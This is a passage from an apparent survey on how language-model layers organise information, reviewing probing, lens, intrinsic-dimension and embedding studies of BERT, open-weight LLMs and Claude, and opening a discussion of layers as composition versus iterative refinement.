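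Zones also need boundaries, and after the initial rise from layer 1 to layer 2, the clearest candidate is between layers 4 and 5. Accuracy rises there by 10.0 points for top-level phrases, 7.0 for swapped words, 6.0 for swapped clauses and 3.9 for subject number. Two of these tasks are syntactic and two are semantic, so this boundary would separate surface features from syntactic and semantic ones. The table therefore supports two loose zones, roughly layers 1 to 4 and 5 to 12, better than three.

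### Phrases, verbs and trees

Jawahar and colleagues ran three other experiments, and not all of them place syntax in the middle layers. In the first, they took 3,000 phrases with labels such as "noun phrase" or "verb phrase", and 500 stretches of text that were not phrases. They represented each by the activations of its first and last words, and the product and difference of those activations. A clustering program sorted them into ten groups without seeing the labels. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how well the groups match the labels, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. It was 0.38 at layer 1, 0.20 at layer 6 and 0.19 at layer 12.

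Phrase type is a syntactic property, yet by this measure it is clearest in the lowest layers. This may be partly because a phrase's first word often indicates its type, and word identity is still prominent at layer 1. For example, "to" in "to demonstrate" suggests a verb phrase. A low NMI in higher layers means that phrase type no longer dominates the distances between activations, but a trained probe might still find it.

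In the second experiment, probes had to predict whether a hidden verb should be singular or plural from the activation at its position. This is hard when other nouns come between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the singular "cabinet" comes between the plural "keys" and "are". Accuracy was above 90% at every layer when there was no distracting noun, but with one it was 40.4% at layer 1 and 75.7% at layer 8. The layer-1 score is below 50%, which suggests that the probe tended to follow the wrong noun. With four distracting nouns, the best layer reached only 48.9%.

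The best layer for subject-verb agreement was 8 for sentences with up to two distractors and 9 for those with three or four. Agreement is clearly syntactic, yet it peaks at about the same layers as most of the semantic tasks. The average distance between subject and verb rose from 1.5 words with no distractors to 13.3 with four, so the later peak may reflect distance more than abstraction.

The third experiment gives the best evidence that depth involves composition. Jawahar and colleagues approximated BERT's sentence vectors with a sum in which each word's embedding is combined with a vector for the word's role. They tried several definitions of role, including the word's place counted from the left and its place in a syntax tree. In layers 1 to 4, roles based on word order fitted at least as well as tree roles. From layer 5 upwards, tree roles fitted best. At layer 9, for example, the mean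 squared error was 0.0249 with tree roles, 0.0284 with left-to-right order and 0.0338 with random trees. The change comes at the same place as the jump in the probing scores, though the advantage of trees over word order is modest.

### Tenney and the classical pipeline

Tenney, Das and Pavlick's *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) reached a similar conclusion with a different method, edge probing. Instead of relying on the classification token, the probe receives the activations for one or two stretches of a sentence and has to label them. Given "he" and "smoked", for example, it might have to label the role "he" plays in the smoking. It receives nothing from outside those stretches, so any information about the rest of the sentence must come from BERT. The eight tasks were parts of speech, constituents (phrases), dependencies (grammatical links between words), named entities,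 semantic roles (who did what to whom), coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing), and two further semantic tasks, proto-roles and relations.

Tenney and colleagues located each task in two ways. For the first, the probe reads a weighted mixture of all layers:

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, h_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the activation for token $i$ at layer $\ell$, layer 0 is the embedding, and $\gamma$ is an overall scale. The weights $s_\ell$ are positive and add up to 1. Training sets them together with the rest of the probe, so a large weight suggests a useful layer. Their average position is the centre of gravity:

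$$\bar{E}_s[\ell] = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s_\ell$$

For the second measure, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. The gain from adding layer $\ell$ is $\Delta_\ell = \mathrm{Score}_\ell - \mathrm{Score}_{\ell-1}$, and the expected layer is the average position of these gains:

$$\bar{E}_\Delta[\ell] = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

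The expected layer is an average position, so it is informative only if the gains are concentrated around it. Suppose a three-layer model's probes score 70 with the embedding alone, 80 with layer 1 added, 84 with layer 2 and 90 with layer 3. The gains are 10, 4 and 6, so the expected layer is (1×10 + 2×4 + 3×6)/20 = 1.8. The nearest layer is 2, which contributed least.

In BERT-large, which has 24 layers, Tenney and colleagues found the order of the classical pipeline: parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles, coreference. BERT-base had broadly the same order, with each task at roughly the same relative depth. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shallow shortcuts that solve the easy examples. Syntactic tasks tended to depend on a few layers,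 while information for semantic tasks was spread across most of the network. For proto-roles and relations, the weights were close to uniform.

Individual sentences could depart from this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. Tenney and colleagues' poster shows that the probes identified its semantic role, as the thing that "he" beat, by layer 2 or 3, and that the entity label then changed from place to organisation over layers 3 to 7. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the probes first labelled "today" as a date and later labelled "china today" as the name of a broadcaster. The pipeline is thus an average over many sentences, and BERT does not have to finish one kind of analysis before starting the next.

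The average depends on which sentences go into it. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, confirmed the experimental findings but disputed the interpretation. They examined context length, the number of tokens a prediction has to span. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations, the expected layer rose as the data included longer examples. When they compared examples of similar length, dependencies always had a lower expected layer than named entities. But when they compared dependencies spanning nine tokens or more with entities spanning three to five, the order reversed.

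By choosing different mixtures of lengths, Slobodkin and colleagues could obtain 196 different orders of seven tasks. This is a serious problem for inferring a fixed pipeline from the averages. But 196 is only about 4% of the 5,040 possible orders, so the results are far from arbitrary. The seven tasks did not include parts of speech, which Tenney and colleagues had placed first, but the results do suggest that some of the apparent move from syntax to semantics is a move from short-range to long-range relations.

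### Niu, Lu and Penn's re-examination

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, applied statistical tests to the published results of both 2019 papers and then ran a new probe on the ten SentEval tasks. They did not repeat the edge-probing experiments.

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Here it compares each task's best layer in Jawahar and colleagues' results with the task's place in the supposed pipeline, where surface tasks are numbered 1, syntactic tasks 2 and semantic tasks 3. It was 0.596 for all ten tasks but only 0.269 without the two surface tasks. With eight tasks, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

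They also assigned each task a different layer, choosing the assignment that maximised the product of the accuracies. This put tense at layer 5 and subject number at layer 9, because their accuracies change little over the upper half of the network. The correlation was 0.455 for all ten tasks but 0.049 without the surface tasks, so only the surface tasks were distinct from the rest.

Their tests of Tenney and colleagues' results are less one-sided. The expected layer correlated strongly with the order of the pipeline (r = 0.933, p = 0.0005), but the centre of gravity did not (r = 0.319, p = 0.44). The unevenness of the gains across layers also correlated strongly with pipeline order (r = −0.869, p = 0.005), with gains more concentrated for tasks early in the pipeline than for later ones. A task whose gains were perfectly even over 24 layers would have an expected layer of 12.5 without being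 located anywhere in particular. A higher expected layer may therefore show only that the information is more spread out.

Niu and colleagues add that the largest gain falls within the first four layers for all eight tasks, and at layer 1 for six of them. They consider the claim that BERT mimics a pipeline "at best, inconclusive". They propose instead that surface, syntactic and semantic information runs in parallel through all the layers, with semantic information spread more evenly. They also object to averaging layer numbers, because the numbers give only an order. That objection seems too strong, since a layer number counts processing steps, but the dispersion of the gains is a more serious problem.

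Niu and colleagues' new probe, GridLoc, shows which words it relies on as well as which layers. Within each layer, a small network assigns a weight to every token in the sentence and uses those weights to combine the activations. A second set of weights combines the layers, and a classifier makes its prediction from the result. Both sets of weights can vary between sentences, whereas Tenney and colleagues used a single set of layer weights per task. Niu and colleagues trained the probe on BERT-base with 20 random seeds, making 30 passes through the data for each, and recorded the weights after every pass.

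The layer weights gave the same result as the tests on the published numbers. Surface tasks relied on lower layers, and syntactic and semantic tasks both relied on middle and upper layers. Over all 600 sets of weights per task, τ was 0.503 with the surface tasks and 0.134 without them. GridLoc can draw on any token, so the overlap between syntax and semantics does not come from Jawahar and colleagues' choice of the classification token.

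The layer weights were also unstable, which reporting a single best layer for each task doesn't show. For a given task, the layer with the highest weight varied between sentences, with a standard deviation that ranged from 0.6 layers for tree depth to 2.4 for tense. On the swapped-words task, changing the random seed changed this standard deviation from 2.16 to 0.78.

The token weights were much steadier. For most sentences the probe relied on the same token at every layer, and the choice made linguistic sense: the verb for tense, the conjunction for swapped clauses, the classification token for sentence length. The exception was tree depth, where the probe relied on different parts of speech at different layers. On average, prepositions got the most weight at layer 3.2, verbs at 5.0 and nouns at 7.3. Distinctions within one level of the pipeline were thus spread over several layers, which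 is hard to reconcile with that level having its own zone.

Niu and colleagues conclude that BERT's structure is linguistically founded but that layers alone do not explain it. GridLoc also has limits. Its weights show where a trained probe attends, and researchers disagree about how far such weights explain even the probe's own predictions.

### Can BERT use everything a probe can read?

Inferring what a model does from what a probe can read requires a further assumption. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) states the strong form of it, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it from the activations. Two lines of work give reasons to doubt this assumption.

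One concerns how much of the work the probe itself does. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always count as label 17, whatever the context. A probe can learn such a control task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Their measure, selectivity, is

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

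They tested it on ELMo, a pre-BERT language model with two contextual layers. At the first layer, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and learned the random labels with 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's accuracy gives little evidence about grammar in ELMo, because the probe did nearly as well on random labels.

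Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. For parts of speech, the linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but clearly more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that a word's identity strongly predicts its part of speech. If so, the usual finding that low layers are best for parts of speech may partly reflect how close those layers are to the words. Selectivity was higher at the second layer in three of their four combinations of task and probe, and slightly lower in the fourth.

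Control tasks have their own problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that scored 74.5% on such a task, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests had indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels comes entirely from the probe, since the activations do encode which word is which. Researchers still use and adapt control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses controls based on a state's position in a chain of reasoning.

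The other line of work removes a property and checks whether the model misses it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech and then deleted the direction the probe relied on. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, the new activation is

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

and $w \cdot h'$ is zero, so the probe has nothing left to read. They then trained another probe on what remained, deleted its directions too, and continued until no linear probe could beat the strategy of always guessing the commonest label. Finally, they let BERT-base predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. The table gives their results for BERT's final layer, with the words visible in the input. Before any deletion, BERT predicted the right word about 94% of the time.

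| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted (of 768) | Word prediction after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

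Coarse parts of speech clearly matter for word prediction, since deleting them does far more damage than deleting random directions. Probes can easily read phrase boundaries, but deleting them makes word prediction marginally better. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from deletion, though six is a small sample. The result for dependency labels is weak evidence, because deleting 738 of 768 directions removes almost all of the activation.

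Elazar and colleagues then tested the pipeline by making the deletions at each layer. With the words visible, deleting coarse parts of speech did the most damage at layer 11, whereas Tenney and colleagues had placed parts of speech early. Probes could read them with over 80% accuracy at every layer. With the word to be predicted hidden, as in most of BERT's training, parts of speech mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, named entities at layer 4, and phrase boundaries at layers 5 to 7. This is closer to a progression, but phrase boundaries, which are syntactic, come after entities.

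Later layers could also rebuild much of what Elazar and colleagues had deleted. When they removed coarse parts of speech from any of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probe accuracy on the following layers recovered to within about 6 to 13 points of normal. If BERT can recompute a property in later layers, it doesn't compute that property in only one place. However, the method deletes only what a linear probe can find, and it may also delete properties correlated with the target.

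### What defenders of the hierarchy can still claim

Amnesic probing is evidence against a stronger claim than the original researchers made. Tenney and colleagues called their study exploratory and warned that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it. Much of the hierarchy still holds as a claim about what probes can read from the layers. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) sums up the research on BERT and finds converging evidence that a broad range of syntactic information can be decoded from the model's activations.

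The evidence for ordering is good at the coarsest level. Surface properties peak in lower layers than the other properties, whether measured by Jawahar and colleagues' accuracies, the gains over an untrained model or GridLoc's weights. Relations over longer distances also tend to need more layers. Both findings fit the idea that information gradually shifts from individual words to their context as depth increases. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reviews work on newer models that places this shift even earlier in the network.

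The evidence that syntax comes before semantics is weaker, though the critics have not refuted the claim. A low correlation over eight tasks is compatible with a real but modest difference, especially if some of the tasks are mislabelled. A convincing test would need many more tasks of each type, matched for context length and for how well a probe can do from word identity alone. It would also need repeated runs to show which peaks are stable.

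## Does the pattern hold in current language models?

Most current language models predict the next token, and this task makes both ends of the network concrete. At the input, the activation at a position encodes little more than which token stands there. At the output, the model multiplies the final activation $h_L$ by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities:

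$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L))$$

Here $\mathrm{norm}$ is a rescaling step.

The final activation is used only to predict the next token. Attention in layer 20 takes information about earlier positions from the output of layer 19 at those positions. Anything that later tokens might need, such as the topic of the text, must therefore be in the residual stream before the last layer. Training does not reward making the topic prominent in the final activation unless it affects the next token. But the residual stream keeps earlier content by default, so abstract information might either disappear towards the end or stay and become less prominent.

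### Shallow and semantic patterns in the MLPs

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, looked for a hierarchy in the MLPs of a 16-layer next-token model trained on Wikipedia articles. Leaving out offsets, they wrote each MLP as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V$$

where $x$ is the incoming activation and $f$ sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of $K$ is a "key" and has a matching row in $V$, its "value". The better $x$ matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the MLP adds to the residual stream. The model has 4,096 keys per layer, or 65,536 in all.

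The researchers took ten random keys from each layer and retrieved the 25 passages of training text that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students described every pattern that at least three of a key's passages shared and labelled it as shallow (such as a repeated phrase) or semantic (such as a common topic). One key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", one in layer 6 to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16.

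Only one person annotated each key, and a key's strongest examples can mislead, as they can in image networks. Geva and colleagues therefore added a test that needs no human judgement. They took the top 50 passages for each of 1,600 keys, deleted the last token and measured how much the key's response changed. The change was smaller in the upper layers, as one would expect if keys there depend less on the exact last token.

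The upper MLPs respond to the most abstract patterns, but their values produce the most concrete output. Multiplying a value by the model's output embeddings shows which tokens it makes more likely. In layers 1 to 10, a value's top token almost never matched the token that followed the passage that most strongly activated its key. From layer 11, the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for random guesses. One value in layer 15 promoted the word "part", which was the next word in 92% of its key's top 50 passages.

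### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Researchers can apply the output embeddings to whole activations too. The logit lens takes the activation at layer $\ell$ and skips all the remaining layers:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$$

The logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if it had to stop at layer $\ell$. It assumes that directions have the same meaning at every layer. The residual stream makes this a reasonable approximation near the final layer, but the approximation gets worse towards the input. If the logit lens gives nonsense at layer 5, the model may have no prediction yet, or it may be encoding one along different directions.

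The tuned lens is meant to correct for this. It first multiplies $h_\ell$ by a matrix $A_\ell$, which the researcher trains separately for each layer so that the reading matches the model's final output as closely as possible. Training the matrix this way can hide intermediate steps, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026). For example, to complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider before it can give the number. If activations that encode "spider" are usually followed by the output "8" in such a context, the matrix will tend to translate them as "8" instead of "spider".

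Both lenses can show how close a layer is to the model's final prediction, but they don't measure how abstract the rest of the layer's content is.

### A high-dimensional phase

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) uses intrinsic dimension, a measure that does not involve output tokens. The intrinsic dimension of a set of activations is the number of independent directions in which they vary locally. A rolled-up sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2, although each of its points has three coordinates.

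They studied Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and OPT-6.7B, which all have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. They took 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections and recorded the activation at the last token, the only position that can draw on the whole sequence.

Their estimator relies on distances between neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^d$. If $r_k$ is the distance from a point to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, doubling the number of neighbours gives

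$$\left(\frac{r_{2k}}{r_k}\right)^d \approx 2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d \approx \frac{\log 2}{\log(r_{2k}/r_k)}$$

If a point's 64th-nearest neighbour is 41% further away than its 32nd, the dimension is about 2. If it is 3.5% further away, the dimension is about 20. Cheng and colleagues combined these distance ratios over all points by maximum likelihood.

The estimated dimensions were on the order of ten, far below 4,096, and they had a clear peak. In four of the models, the dimension rose from about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen again by layer 20, a relative depth of roughly 0.2 to 0.6. In OPT the peak came later, at layers 17 to 23, or about 0.5 to 0.7. All five models had another, usually smaller peak near the end. The dimension stayed low at every layer when the researchers shuffled the text's tokens, and untrained models had no peak. The peak therefore depends on what the model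 has learned about ordered text.

A high dimension is not the same as abstraction, so Cheng and colleagues also examined which sequences were close to each other. For two layers A and B and $N$ sequences, they calculated the information imbalance

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i} r^B_{i,\,n_A(i)}$$

where $n_A(i)$ is the nearest neighbour of sequence $i$ at layer A and $r^B$ is that neighbour's rank at layer B. With 10,000 sequences, an average rank of 500 gives 0.1 and an average rank of 5,000, which is what chance would produce, gives 1.

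The imbalance from a given layer back to the first layer generally peaked around the high-dimensional phase, though less clearly in OLMo. Sequences that were nearest neighbours in that phase had been far apart at the input. The input vector mainly encodes the last token, so sequences that end in the same word start out close together. By the middle layers, something else determines which sequences are close. At the peak, different models tended to agree on which sequences were neighbours. Near the output, the first layer became more informative about the current layer again in all five models. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a return to surface-level information for predicting the next token.

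They also found that models in which the phase began earlier predicted text better (ρ = 0.65, p = 0.01). They counted each combination of model and text collection as a separate data point, although there were only five models, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

### Do surface, syntactic and semantic information keep their order?

Cheng and colleagues trained probes at every layer on five of the ten tasks that Jawahar and colleagues had used on BERT. The results can be compared fairly directly, though Jawahar's probes used the classification token and Cheng's used the last token of the sentence.

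Accuracy on sentence length, one of the two surface tasks, fell sharply from around the start of the high-dimensional phase, even in OPT, where the phase comes late. Accuracy on word content, the other surface task, dropped after the first few layers but tended to rise again after the phase. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model is again encoding specific words as it prepares its output.

The other three tasks were detecting swapped words, classed as syntactic, and detecting swapped clauses and randomly replaced words, both classed as semantic. Accuracy on all three generally peaked or nearly peaked within the high-dimensional phase, then stayed fairly constant up to the last layer. OLMo was a partial exception, with some late peaks. Accuracy showed the same pattern for classifiers of film review sentiment and toxic comments, and the probing results also held for a smaller and a larger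 Pythia model.

The coarse ordering found in BERT therefore also appears in these models. Sentence length is easiest to read in the early layers, while syntactic and semantic properties take more layers to become readable. The finer ordering, syntax before semantics, does not appear. The syntactic and semantic curves rise over the same layers and then level off, so almost any later layer could have the highest score. However, one syntactic task and two semantic tasks are too few to rule out a small difference.

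The flat curves also mean that probes could read syntactic and semantic properties from the last layers about as well as from the middle ones, so the model does not discard this information when it predicts the next token. However, the probes were small MLPs, which can compute some of these properties themselves. Linear probes might have been less accurate on the last layers.

### Middle layers as text embeddings

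If the last layers keep abstract information but give more weight to the next token, methods that compare whole activations should do worse there. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) took text embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts) from each layer in turn and tested them on 32 tasks from a public benchmark, such as grouping scientific papers by subject and finding duplicate questions. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which uses recurrence instead of attention.

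On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) also reports that intermediate layers did better by at least 2% in Pythia, Mamba and a modified language model called LLM2Vec.

The lower end of this range is weak evidence. The best of several dozen layers will usually score slightly higher than the last layer by chance, even if all the layers are equally good. An improvement of 16% is harder to explain that way.

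These results and the flat probing curves can both be right, even though they seem to conflict, because the two methods test different things. A trained probe can extract one property from an activation and discard the rest. But 22 of the 32 embedding tasks use no trained classifier, and their scores depend on distances or similarities between complete vectors. A model could retain a text's topic through the last layer and still do badly on these tasks if the next token has become the main influence on which activations are close together.

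Skean and colleagues explain the advantage of the middle layers by compression. They take the activations of all the tokens in a text as the rows of a matrix $Z$ and calculate the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^\top$, which show how the activations are spread over different directions. With $p_i$ as each eigenvalue's share of the total, the entropy is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy is 0.69 if two directions have equal shares and 0.06 if one of them has 99%. In Pythia it dipped strongly in the middle layers, and more so in larger versions of the model. In BERT it stayed high throughout, and in Mamba it changed little with depth.

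Skean and colleagues found compression in Pythia's middle layers, where Cheng and colleagues had found a high dimension. Both can be right, because Skean's team compared tokens within one text, while Cheng's team compared the last tokens of different texts. The tokens within a text may become more alike while texts come to differ from each other in more ways. Studies also measure dimension in different ways. Cheng and colleagues note that earlier work by Valeriani and colleagues placed semantic information in a low-dimensional phase, and they attribute this partly to Valeriani's team averaging over tokens instead of using the last one.

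Comparing image models is one way to test whether predicting the next item causes the pattern. Skean and colleagues compared five vision transformers. Four were trained with class labels or by other methods that do not predict patches in sequence, and their accuracy at recognising objects increased all the way to the final layers. The fifth, AIM, predicts an image patch by patch, as a language model predicts text token by token. Its accuracy peaked in the middle layers, and it showed the same dip in entropy as Pythia.

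They conclude that this kind of sequential prediction is the main cause of the dip. This is plausible, but it cannot fully explain why middle layers make better embeddings, because BERT's middle layers also beat its last layer and BERT does not predict text in sequence. BERT does have to predict specific words at its output, which may matter more. AIM also differs from the other vision models in more than its training objective, so a firm conclusion would require comparing models that differ only in their objective.

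Further training can change the pattern too. Qwen 2.5-Math, a version of Qwen 2.5 with extra training on mathematics and step-by-step reasoning, kept a higher entropy than the original model. Skean and colleagues suggest that Qwen 2.5-Math retains more context for later reasoning steps.

### Features shared between languages

An English sentence and its Chinese translation have almost no tokens in common, so a feature that responds to both is abstract in the sense that it does not depend on particular words. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports such features in the middle layers.

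*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) examines models that its researchers trained on different mixtures of languages. A cross-layer transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates a model's MLPs using sparse features that can each contribute to several later layers. The models used very similar features for different languages, and the processing that produces text in a particular language emerged in the later layers. This processing relied partly on a small set of features in the final layers that identify the language. The researchers could suppress one language and substitute another by changing these features.

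Some models were trained without any English and still developed the same shared structure, so the sharing does not depend on English serving as a common language. However, the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, favoured English, so the early layers had to specialise in putting the words of other languages back together. The number of layers a model needs for low-level work may therefore depend on the language of the text.

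The depth at which sharing between languages is greatest depends on the measure used. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes an analysis of multilingual models in which the correlation between activations for different languages rose until about three-quarters of the way through the network and then fell.

Features shared between languages can encode grammar rather than meaning in the usual sense. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) used sparse autoencoders on Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, and found shared directions for grammatical number, gender and tense. When the researchers removed only the multilingual features, classifiers for these concepts performed at nearly chance level across languages. These features are abstract because they do not depend on any one language's words or endings, but most of them would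 count as morphology or syntax in a linguistic hierarchy.

### What Claude's middle layers can put into words

The open-weight models above are small compared with current commercial ones. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides evidence from Anthropic's own larger models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a change in the activation at layer $\ell$ would affect what the model outputs, either immediately or later. The Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each number in a final activation changes in response to a small change in each number at layer $\ell$. The researchers average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

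$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

They then read the activation with

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The average includes later positions $t'$, so the readings can contain words that the model could use later but is not about to output.

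In one experiment, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. At a single token position partway through the word "crookedly", the readings went from the general task ("arithmetic" and "math") at lower layers to the intermediate result, "nine", and then the answer, "seven". In the last few layers they switched to "edly", the next token to copy.

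The researchers divided the network into three regions. In roughly the first third, the readings were mostly noise. Between relative depths of about 0.38 and 0.92, they contained coherent concepts that often persisted over several token positions. Beyond 0.92, the readings mostly matched the next token. The researchers call the middle region a workspace, after a theory of human consciousness. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the workspace's content to the brain activity that people can describe and control.

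The early boundary might simply be an artefact of a lens that fails in the lower layers, as the researchers acknowledge. They therefore tested it with a method that does not rely on the lens. They replaced the embedding of a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries:

$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

They varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and recorded where the resulting activation lay between those for the two pure countries. In the early layers, it moved gradually from one to the other. From a relative depth of about 0.38 onward, it stayed near one country's activation and then switched abruptly to the other's. Something seems to change at that depth, at least in how the model handles ambiguous names.

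Interventions show that the model uses these concepts. On the question about the animal that spins webs, swapping the lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers.

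The method also reveals sharing between languages. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the middle layers showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. When they replaced "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long".

In the middle layers, from 0.38 to 0.92, the model represents concepts it could put into a word, alongside a large amount of low-level information. The directions that the lens picks out never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Most of the sparse-autoencoder features that did not align with these directions concerned low-level syntax and bookkeeping. The model could also track the number of characters in a line and break it at the right place without the count appearing in the lens. In addition, the lens can find only concepts that correspond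 to single tokens.

### Where the measures place abstraction

The table gives approximate relative depths.

| Study | Model | Measure | Where abstraction is highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues | 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia | human labels for the patterns that activate MLP keys | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B | intrinsic dimension | 0.2 to 0.6 |
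| Cheng and colleagues | OPT-6.7B | intrinsic dimension | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Cheng and colleagues | the same five models | probes for syntax and semantics | maximum reached during the high-dimensional phase, then mostly flat |
| Skean and colleagues | Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba, BERT | scores on text-embedding tasks | often near 0.5 |
| *Brain-Language Model Alignment* | multilingual models | correlation between languages | about 0.75 |
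| *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | concepts readable with the Jacobian lens | 0.38 to 0.92 |

The measures differ most in the last layers. Embedding scores, correlations between languages and the Jacobian lens all show a decline before the output, but the probes mostly do not, and Geva and colleagues found semantic patterns up to the final layer. The probes show that abstract information is still present, while the embedding scores show that it has less influence on the overall activation. Geva and colleagues labelled what the MLPs respond to, which can be abstract even when their output is a specific word.

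Estimates of where abstraction begins also differ. The high-dimensional phase starts at a depth of about 0.2 in most of the open-weight models, while the first coherent concepts appear in Claude at 0.38. These figures come from different models and different measures, so they cannot establish whether larger models start later. Applying the Jacobian lens and the intrinsic-dimension estimate to the same model would show whether the difference comes from the models or the measures.

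## Do layers build new features or refine existing ones?

Probes and lenses show what an activation contains at a given depth, but not how the layers produced it. There are two main accounts of how layers do this. In composition, each layer combines the features of the layer below into new ones. In refinement, successive layers correct the same features, so the score for "dog" might go from 0.4 to 0.7 to 0.8.

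Neighbouring layers are easier to analyse with a shared tool if they refine the same features than if each adds new ones. The two accounts also imply different results when a layer is deleted. If layer 6 builds on features that only layer 5 produces, deleting layer 5 should ruin the computation in every later layer. If layer 5 only refines an estimate from layer 4, layer 6 will receive a slightly worse estimate after the deletion, and the network's output should change little.

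### Refinement and the update rule

Zeiler and Fergus's pictures fit the view that layers compose new features from earlier ones. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) accepted the pictures as evidence about plain convolutional networks, but proposed that layers refine existing features in networks that carry a running activation. They studied ResNets and highway networks, an earlier design in which learned gates control how much of each number the network copies and how much it replaces. A ResNet is made of residual blocks, each with a few convolutional layers and a skip connection around them. The blocks come in groups, and the activation keeps the same dimensions within each group.

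Let $a_k$ be the value of one unit after block $k$ of a group, and $A$ the value that the unit is converging on. If every block gives an unbiased estimate of the same feature, then

$$\mathbb{E}[a_k - A] = 0$$

where the average runs over all images. The same holds for the previous block, and subtracting one equation from the other gives $\mathbb{E}[a_k - a_{k-1}] = 0$. In a ResNet, $a_k = a_{k-1} + F_k$, where $F_k$ is the block's update to that unit, so

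$$\mathbb{E}[F_k] = 0$$

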